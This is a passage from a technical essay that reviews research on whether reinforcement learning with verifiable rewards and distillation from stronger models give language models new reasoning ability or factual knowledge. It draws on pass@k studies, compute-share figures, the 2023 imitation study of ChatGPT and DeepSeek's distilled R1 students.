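They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The trained model's answers scored like those the base model readily writes itself. They concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by the makers of some of the models they tested, had taken the opposite view, calling the improvement a genuine enhancement and "not merely reranking".

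The perplexity result is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because it covers only two problems and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few improbable tokens that determine the solution. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limit, the trained models were still far below it. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

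Later tests have produced both patterns. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints and found that its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before reinforcement learning. That is fair for the 94.5 per cent of problems it could already solve, but the share it could not solve in 256 attempts also fell by more than two fifths.

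### Gains that averages hide

A model's pass@256 on a benchmark can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard RLVR made 5.4 per cent of problems newly solvable and 6.3 per cent no longer solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including on a benchmark outside the training data, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

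Counts of problems solved only after training need a control, because some problems will switch from unsolved to solved between two samples from the same model. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 37 per cent of the time. The gain is evidence that training helped only if it exceeds what a second set of 256 attempts by the base model would produce.

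The losses seem to be concentrated on problems that the base model solves only through repeated sampling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found training riskiest on these problems. This is probably because most groups of attempts at such a problem contain no correct solution to reinforce, while updates from other problems make correct solutions even rarer. The proposed remedy is to keep the model close to its original probabilities on those problems. If this works, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw comes at least partly from a flaw in the training method.

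The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the same checkpoints were first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@32. However, a rise in pass@32 is weak evidence that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand attempts to one in ten, pass@32 rises from 3 to 97 per cent, but the base model already had a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in a thousand attempts.

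### Experiments with known pre-training data

Even well-controlled results on a public benchmark don't show which skills the base model had already encountered in pre-training. Some researchers therefore test reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that web text is unlikely to cover. ProRL, a 2025 method of prolonged reinforcement learning, improved results on such tasks where base models do badly. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pre-training data to try to reconcile such results with the pass@k curves.

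The researchers pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. With 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. The researchers then ran RLVR on problems from one range of difficulty at a time.

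On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on kinds of problem that pre-training covers well. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, by up to 42 per cent. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. The arithmetic of long chains predicts this, since problems at the edge of a model's ability are hard enough for it to learn from, but it still solves some of them.

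In another experiment, reinforcement learning extended a skill to a new setting, such as from a story about a zoo to one about a school, only when pre-training had included enough basic examples from the new setting. It failed when the new setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. When the new setting made up 1 per cent, with only two-operation examples, the trained model could solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

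Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, a mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent. This matters for distillation because a rival can use text from a teacher model in mid-training.

These experiments used tiny models and one kind of puzzle, and "almost none in 128 attempts" could still mean a success rate of one in a few thousand. Chess allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then ran RLVR on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct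 moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had been unlikely, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

"Improbable" here meant a probability below 5 per cent. A model that plays a move 4 per cent of the time will almost certainly play it at least once in 256 tries. For single moves, much of what the researchers call "tail discovery" would therefore count as elicitation, although the model could still have failed to solve a puzzle that needs several such moves in a row.

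Their other main result concerns how far reinforcement learning depends on pre-training. They fitted the score after reinforcement learning with a formula of this form:

score = f(pre-training loss) + g(model size, pre-training tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 for strength. Models with more pre-training also improved faster, since g grew with the number of pre-training tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that a lower pre-training loss also led to better results after reinforcement learning in a commercial coding model from Cursor. On this evidence, a developer with weak pre-training cannot expect reinforcement learning to close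 the gap, because the better base model starts higher and gains more from the same training.

### The share of computing

Developers have moved much of their effort to this stage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pre-training grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4 but has grown little since, and companies have turned to reinforcement learning instead. Few of them publish how they divide their effort between the two.

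*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the processor hours used to train Olmo 3. For the 32B Think model, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took 96,561 hours, about 8 per cent of the total, while all earlier stages took 1,120,912. For the 7B model, the share was about 4 per cent. These figures cover only the final runs. More than 90 per cent of the project's computing for reinforcement learning went into experiments and failed runs, a higher proportion than for pre-training. When experiments and failed runs are included, reinforcement learning accounts for roughly a sixth of all the project's computing.

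Some commercial models are trained with much more reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more computing than the base model's pre-training. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20 to 28 per cent over the range they modelled.

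These percentages are hard to compare because they use different units. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently than training on it. If each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning, a 20 per cent share of the operations makes up a third of the total cost. Cursor's figure still shows that premise 1, read as the claim that pre-training takes most of the compute, no longer holds for every model.

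### Why a teacher cannot supply this stage

Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects that the attempts, which take most of the computing in reinforcement learning, cannot come from another model. Reinforcement learning works by finding which of the model's own habits lead to right answers and which lead to wrong ones. A teacher's failures show the teacher's bad habits, which the student may not share, and its successes may rely on methods that the student would never use.

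In principle, a program can correct for this by giving each borrowed answer a weight equal to the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. For long answers, these weights are almost zero. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. If a student gives each of 10,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent lower than the teacher does, the weight is 0.99^10,000, or about 10^−44. A developer can drop the weights and train on the teacher's correct answers, but that is output imitation, and it doesn't train the student on its own mistakes.

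A rival can buy inputs to reinforcement learning, such as practice problems, grading and a first set of reasoning traces. Traces that raise a model's success rate on a type of problem from one in a million to one in a hundred let it practise on problems that previously gave no training signal.

A stronger view is that such text does little more than give a model its start, and that the large gains come from RLVR. On this view, the usual bottleneck is the supply of varied problems with reliable checkers. R1-Zero is evidence that a developer can do without such text, as is the model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). That model began reinforcement learning with no earlier training on reasoning traces and used no text from other companies' models. It kept improving over thousands of updates and reached 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-written text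 from its training data, though some reasoning traces from the web may have remained.

Neither model is evidence that reinforcement learning can replace pre-training. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 3.55 trillion in mid-training before reinforcement learning began.

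## Training on a stronger model's answers: style and facts

Reinforcement learning needs a model's own attempts, which a rival cannot buy, but a stronger model's finished answers are easy to get. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT, and many of them reported near parity with ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims, and much of the scepticism about distillation comes from its findings. The 2024 conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added tests of mathematics and summarisation.

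### Copying ChatGPT

The team trained three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They built their main dataset without the API, because users had already posted many of ChatGPT's answers on the web. It contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats, about 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT and human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and each model went through its data once.

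About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which system wrote which. They judged about 70 per cent of the 13B model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

On all four benchmarks that Gudibande and colleagues used, however, training on more ChatGPT text left scores flat or lowered them, whereas using a larger base model raised them steadily. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (short factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K. The team concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get the model to use knowledge it already has. These conclusions are the first and third premises of the argument about distillation.

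The gains from larger base models don't show that imitation works better on them. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B was three points ahead of LLaMA 7B before either was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That training lowered both scores, but the 13B model kept its advantage from pre-training and was then five points ahead.

### Imitating one task and imitating everything

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which tries to copy everything a model does, from task-specific imitation, which copies one skill. For task-specific imitation, they made a dataset of 6,000 factual questions with answers. They took ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar but distinct pairs with answers of a few words. They also collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in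 per cent and, for news summaries, a score for word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | task-specific | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | task-specific | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

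Training on the 6,000 pairs closed almost two thirds of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. This gain is very unlikely to have come from knowledge passed on from ChatGPT, since 6,000 short answers cover a tiny part of Wikipedia and most of the test questions are about other things. Some generated questions may have matched test questions, but more likely the training elicited facts the model already had by teaching it to answer briefly.

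That also weakens the team's advice that building better base models is the best way to improve. The 7B model trained on 6,000 synthetic pairs scored higher than the 13B model without that training, and the pairs cost far less than pre-training a model almost twice the size.

Broad imitation lowered scores on Natural Questions but raised the 7B model's summarisation score by 6.6 points, compared with 7.1 points from task-specific data. The article contains the facts needed for a summary, so the model benefits from learning ChatGPT's writing style without needing ChatGPT's knowledge.

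Part of the fall on Natural Questions may come from the scoring rather than a loss of knowledge, because the benchmark counts only exact matches and a chatty sentence that contains the right name can score zero. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) adds another possible cause. A small Qwen model kept more of its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when it trained on text it had rewritten itself than on text that GPT-4.1 had rewritten. A stronger teacher did not remove the damage, which suggests that the damage comes from the difference between the text and the student's own way of writing.

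### Why raters approved of wrong answers

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time before imitation training and 81 per cent of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 per cent of the time. The correlation between the lengths of the model's answers and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 for two answers from ChatGPT. Most of this change occurred within the first 20 million tokens. By then, GPT-4 also judged 99 per cent of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57 per cent.

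One of their example questions is how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model according to the total reward of each attempt, which varies a great deal by chance. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which makes the adjustments less noisy by estimating how much reward to expect. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, and it had an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary.

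The imitation model's answer had the same three parts and the same confident tone. But it included the false claim that REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action" (REINFORCE has no critic), and the rest of its list was wrong too. The crowd workers were not specialists, and a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell which answer is correct. GPT-4 was only slightly better as a judge. Its ratings favoured ChatGPT somewhat more than the crowd workers' ratings did, but followed the same trends.

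The imitation models also learned ChatGPT's caution, and produced less toxic text as they trained on more of its answers. This kind of copying is valuable to a developer that already has a strong base model, because it saves paying people to write examples of good behaviour.

### How a model stores facts

A model does not always learn a fact from a sentence that states it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pre-trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, who appeared in the pre-training biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

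A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when the training data included five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order. Using a larger model or different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem when the training data had only one version.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations as it processed a biography. In the single-version model, the classifier could almost never identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the sentences that came before it, so it did not recall the employer from the person's name alone. After varied training, the classifier could identify all six facts as soon as the person's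 name appeared.

A dataset of a teacher's answers may state a fact only once, in one wording. Seeing facts so rarely and in so few wordings would also explain why Yang's model, described earlier, learned little from 265 documents until GPT-4 Turbo rewrote their contents many times.

How much a model learns also depends on how often each fact is repeated. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, counting every wording, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, models with 100 exposures to the useful facts stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without that text. Pre-training on the web provides enough repetition for well-known facts, since a single pass may contain the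 same fact thousands of times.

If every ten tokens of a teacher's text stated a new fact worth 10 bits, roughly enough to specify a year within the last thousand, 150 million tokens would contain 150 million bits. That is about 0.6 per cent of what a 13B model can store at 2 bits per parameter, even though the assumed density is far higher than that of ordinary chat. At the same density, buying 23 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, could provide nearly enough information to fill such a model. But the student would need to be trained on each fact many times and in many forms, so the buyer would in effect be running another stage of pre-training. Much of the same information is already on the public web, where a rival can get it without paying for a teacher's answers.

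### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A stronger teacher's answers contain facts that the student has never learned, and training on these can do harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's base model PaLM 2-S, with questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the remaining facts by how often the model was right when it chose the most probable token at each step: always (highly known), sometimes (maybe known) or never (weakly known).

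They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

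accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts, continuing to train until the model learns them should lower its score by about 4 points. The measured score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

The damage was worst when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy peaked at 37.5 per cent and had fallen to 25.8 per cent after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

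The best training set consisted of facts that the model recalled correctly only some of the time. Training on it raised accuracy on other facts of that kind to 69.9 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent after training only on facts that the model recalled reliably. This supports the view that the 6,000 synthetic questions elicited knowledge the model already had, because training on inconsistently recalled facts can improve recall of facts outside the training set.

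Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown to it, the model then attempted only 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent, but wrong answers fell much further, from 57 to about 22 per cent. It is hard to replace answers this way when copying a stronger model, because finding out which of the teacher's facts are new to the student takes many attempts per fact.

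Researchers still disagree about why learning new facts damages old ones. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. They found that training on questions about one kind of fact, such as locations, also hurt answers about others, such as founders. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the damage to interference between similar memories. In its experiments, a model that learned that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece began to misplace real cities such as Milan. When the new places had names like "Loc_fcfb42", the model learned many of them without this effect. A general habit of guessing should have caused damage with both kinds of name, so this result favours interference, at least for closely related facts. In the same paper, keeping the model's output probabilities close to their old values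 during training reduced the damage. If that proves general, the harm comes from the usual fine-tuning method and not from new facts as such.

Gekhman's finding explains less of the Berkeley experiment than Gudibande and colleagues' reasoning suggests. They argued that imitating a better model teaches the student to guess, and they recommended avoiding new knowledge in fine-tuning. But their models were trained on the data for only one pass, and in Gekhman's experiment unknown facts did almost no harm early in training. Gekhman's team also tested only one model and only short answers. The switch to a conversational style is at least as good an explanation for the fall from 20 to 15 per cent on Natural Questions.

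### Factual recall in newer distilled models

Later students trained on far better material, including long reasoning traces, which bring large gains in mathematics and code. Their recall of facts has not improved in the same way. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's output with the models those students started from, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after distillation.

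| Starting model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 28.5 | 79.0 |

Every student's average fell, and none came noticeably closer to R1 on SimpleQA. This does not directly test whether facts can transfer, because this kind of training concentrates on mathematics and code and makes little attempt to teach facts. The loss is also not specific to distillation. Yao and colleagues found similar falls in models trained by reinforcement learning alone, while R1, which had both kinds of training, did better than DeepSeek's ordinary assistant model. They suggest that the students often still contain the fact but fail to retrieve it, for instance because they repeat the same mistaken line of thought.

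Model size sets a firmer limit on factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 open models with known parameter counts, size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores, and a model ten times larger scored about 16 points higher. Newer open models did better than older ones of the same size on GPQA Diamond, which relies heavily on reasoning, with scores rising about 2 points a month. Scores on the obscure questions rose about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

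Li's explanation is that a developer can fit better reasoning into the same number of parameters, but each fact, such as the year a contest began, takes up its own space. Li estimates that a 32-billion-parameter student of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would score about 21 points lower on these questions even with perfect training. The study did not separate distilled models from others, and its scores understate the knowledge of models that often decline to answer. Still, it covers models released from September 2023 to June 2026, when training on other models' text became routine, and the practice had no visible effect on how many facts a model of a given size can recall. The limit applies to a student smaller than its teacher. A rival with an equally large model has room for the facts but must still train the model on them.

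More thinking time makes up for little of this. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, switching on a reasoning mode raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but it didn't help on the most obscure questions. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports tests in which students took on the overconfidence that their teachers had acquired in reinforcement learning, and invented answers to factual questions when they might have expressed doubt.

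*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a medical study, found that a student trained on a stronger model's reasoning chose the right final answer more often, but its reasoning steps contained more factual errors. The error rate rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points for most kinds of step. The distilled model's reasoning was less reliable even when both it and the original model reached the right answer.

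### Which conclusions still hold

The Berkeley team's finding about raters has held up well. In Raghavendra's comparison, a newer judge, GPT-4o, failed in the same way, overwhelmingly preferring the model that was worse at mathematics. Preference ratings from people or models are therefore little evidence that a copy matches its teacher.

The conclusion about facts also holds, and the later work on knowledge storage supports it better than the original benchmark scores did. Training on a modest number of answers adds few facts to a model, and a small student cannot store all of a large teacher's knowledge.

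The claim that imitation does not improve coding and problem-solving is much weaker. The Berkeley students were small models from 2019 and 2023, trained mostly on everyday chats with short answers and little worked reasoning. Their largest dataset was less than a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Flat GSM8K scores under those conditions are weak evidence about what a student can learn from solutions that spell out each step. Such solutions can help even when their final answers are wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the mathematics accuracy of students trained on correct ones. Much of what these students learned must therefore be a way of working through problems, which a teacher's text can evidently pass on.

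Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is of limited use when there is a large gap between the student's base model and the teacher, a condition that later sceptics often leave out. They expected that one developer could easily copy another's behaviour if the two had equally good base models. Their experiment tested only students far weaker than ChatGPT, so it does not measure how much a laboratory with a strong base model can gain from imitation.

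## Training on a stronger model's reasoning

The imitation models of 2023 trained mostly on chats in which ChatGPT gave a finished answer. Newer models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and a student model can train on that text too. Training on these traces is the hardest case for the claim that a teacher's output only brings out ability the base model already has, because a trace shows how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself.

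### What a trace adds to an answer

A student model might be trained on the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, but not by both?" with only the answer, 51, as its target. To predict 51, the network has to either do the whole calculation internally before it writes anything or memorise the question and answer.

A teacher's trace might read:

> There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 multiples of 3 and 16 multiples of 6. So 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Wait, let me check this on the numbers 1 to 6. Only 2, 3 and 4 qualify, which makes 3, but my method gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 because it still counts the 6. I should subtract the shared multiples twice, which gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, the right answer. So 50 + 33 − 32 = 51.

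The next-token loss now applies to every step. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.95 to each of the three counts but only 0.05 to the word "twice". Its loss is 0.05 on each count and 3.0 on "twice", so most of the correction goes to the step that the student would have got wrong. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer can't single out a step like this, because it gives every token of a failed attempt the same penalty.

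The trace also contains a mistake, a test that reveals it and a correction, which textbook solutions usually leave out. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly says that human-written training examples often lack explicit reflection and checking. A student that learns to reflect and check its work uses more tokens, and so more computation, on each problem, and it catches some of its own errors.

### DeepSeek's six students

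DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning on a larger set of examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The larger set held about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). To build this set, DeepSeek had the model from the second stage write candidate solutions, kept the best, and added examples of writing and other ordinary tasks.

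In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six student models. It had made the students by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt for AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (contest mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates competitors on a scale like that of chess.

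| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
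| R1 after its second stage | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

These results differ sharply from the flat scores in the Berkeley experiment. Even the 7B student scored 46 points higher on AIME than GPT-4o, a leading assistant model of 2024, which scored 9.3 per cent.

All six students scored below R1. The 32B student was 7.2 points behind on AIME, 8.7 on LiveCodeBench and 9.4 on GPQA. The gap on MATH-500 was 3.0 points, but both models were near the maximum score, and the student failed about twice as many problems as R1. On Codeforces it was 338 rating points behind, which on a chess-type scale gives it about a one-in-eight chance of beating R1. It did worst on obscure facts, where Yao and colleagues found it far behind R1.

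The model from the second stage is a better comparison than the finished R1 because it generated the traces. The 32B student came very close to that model on tasks where the question supplies most of what a solver needs. It was 1.4 points behind on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and level on Codeforces. It was still 8.6 points behind on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning skill. The student did have the advantage of learning from text that was better than its teacher's average, because DeepSeek selected the best solutions.

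The students' scores depended heavily on the base model. After training on the same examples, the 1.5B student scored 28.9 per cent on AIME and the 32B student scored 72.6 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the 70B Llama student did slightly worse than the 32B Qwen student on AIME and Codeforces.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also took the base model of the 32B student and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That is about as many as R1-Zero had. The result was well below the distilled student on every shared test:

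| Qwen2.5 32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

They concluded that small models do better by learning from a stronger model than through large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes enormous computing power and may still not match those results. They added that going beyond the current frontier may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

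The distilled student still depended on reinforcement learning, because its traces came from a model trained that way. DeepSeek in effect compared reinforcement learning on a small model with reinforcement learning on a much larger model whose best outputs the small one then learned to copy. The second route is attractive to a rival because someone else has paid for the larger model's reinforcement learning.

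The 32B student had already had a great deal of pre-training, so this comparison does not show that distillation can replace pre-training, although it is sometimes taken to. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The student's base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, trained on 18 trillion, so by this estimate its pre-training took about as much compute as that of R1's base model. The Llama 8B student, whose base model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, had roughly a fifth as much and scored 50.4 per cent on AIME, against 74.0 for the model that wrote its traces. These results are consistent with a student needing pre-training comparable to its teacher's to rival it on reasoning.

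### One attempt and many attempts

Other comparisons of reinforcement learning and distillation reached conflicting results. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reconciles them by separating performance on a single attempt from performance over many attempts. It found that reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt more than distillation does, but that distillation is more efficient at widening the reasoning boundary, which lets the model solve more complex problems when it has many attempts.

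The paper's explanation is that distillation is "mode-covering" and reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, here a way of solving a problem that a model often uses. Write q(y) for the teacher's probability of producing solution y and p(y) for the student's. Output imitation lowers the student's average loss on the teacher's text:

loss = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

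If the teacher uses a method one time in five and the student almost never does, −log p(y) is very large for that method, and so is the loss. The student can bring it down only by giving the method some probability. Reinforcement learning instead raises the expected reward, where r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one:

expected reward = Σ p(y) r(y)

Here a method that the student never uses adds nothing to the sum, so the formula doesn't penalise the student for leaving it out. The sum is highest when the student puts all its probability on the method that works most often.

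For example, suppose 100 problems look alike to the model. Method A solves 60 of them, method B another 30 and method C the last 10. The base model tries A on 30 per cent of attempts and B on 2 per cent. It never tries C, and the rest of its attempts are useless. The teacher tries A on 50 per cent of attempts, B on 30 per cent and C on 20 per cent.

| Model | A | B | C | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts |
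|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 19% | 82% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| After distillation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 41% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning gives the best single-attempt score here, but the trained model can no longer solve the problems that need B. The trained models in Yue's experiments fell behind their base models in a similar way. Distillation gives a lower single-attempt score because the student uses the less common methods in half its attempts, but the student can still solve every problem given enough attempts.

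A real model can read a problem and learn which method suits it. If the distilled student in this example learned through reinforcement learning to choose correctly every time, it could solve all 100 problems at the first attempt. The base model could reach at most 90, because it would never try C and so never be rewarded for it. This is why the conference paper treats a distilled model's reasoning boundary as a guide to its ceiling after further reinforcement learning. The paper recommends testing defences against copying by giving the student many attempts at each problem. If a defence lowers only the single-attempt score, a rival may be able to repair the weakness with reinforcement learning.

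The example suggests how the paper and DeepSeek's comparison can both be right, though they seem to conflict because distillation won on single attempts too in DeepSeek's comparison. If A and B each solved 30 problems and C solved 40, reinforcement learning could reach at most 30 per cent on a single attempt, and the distilled student would reach 32. A student gains on both measures when its teacher uses productive methods that the student would not find by practice, which is more likely when the teacher is far ahead. R1 was probably far enough ahead of Qwen2.5 32B for this to happen.

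### Whether the student gains new ability

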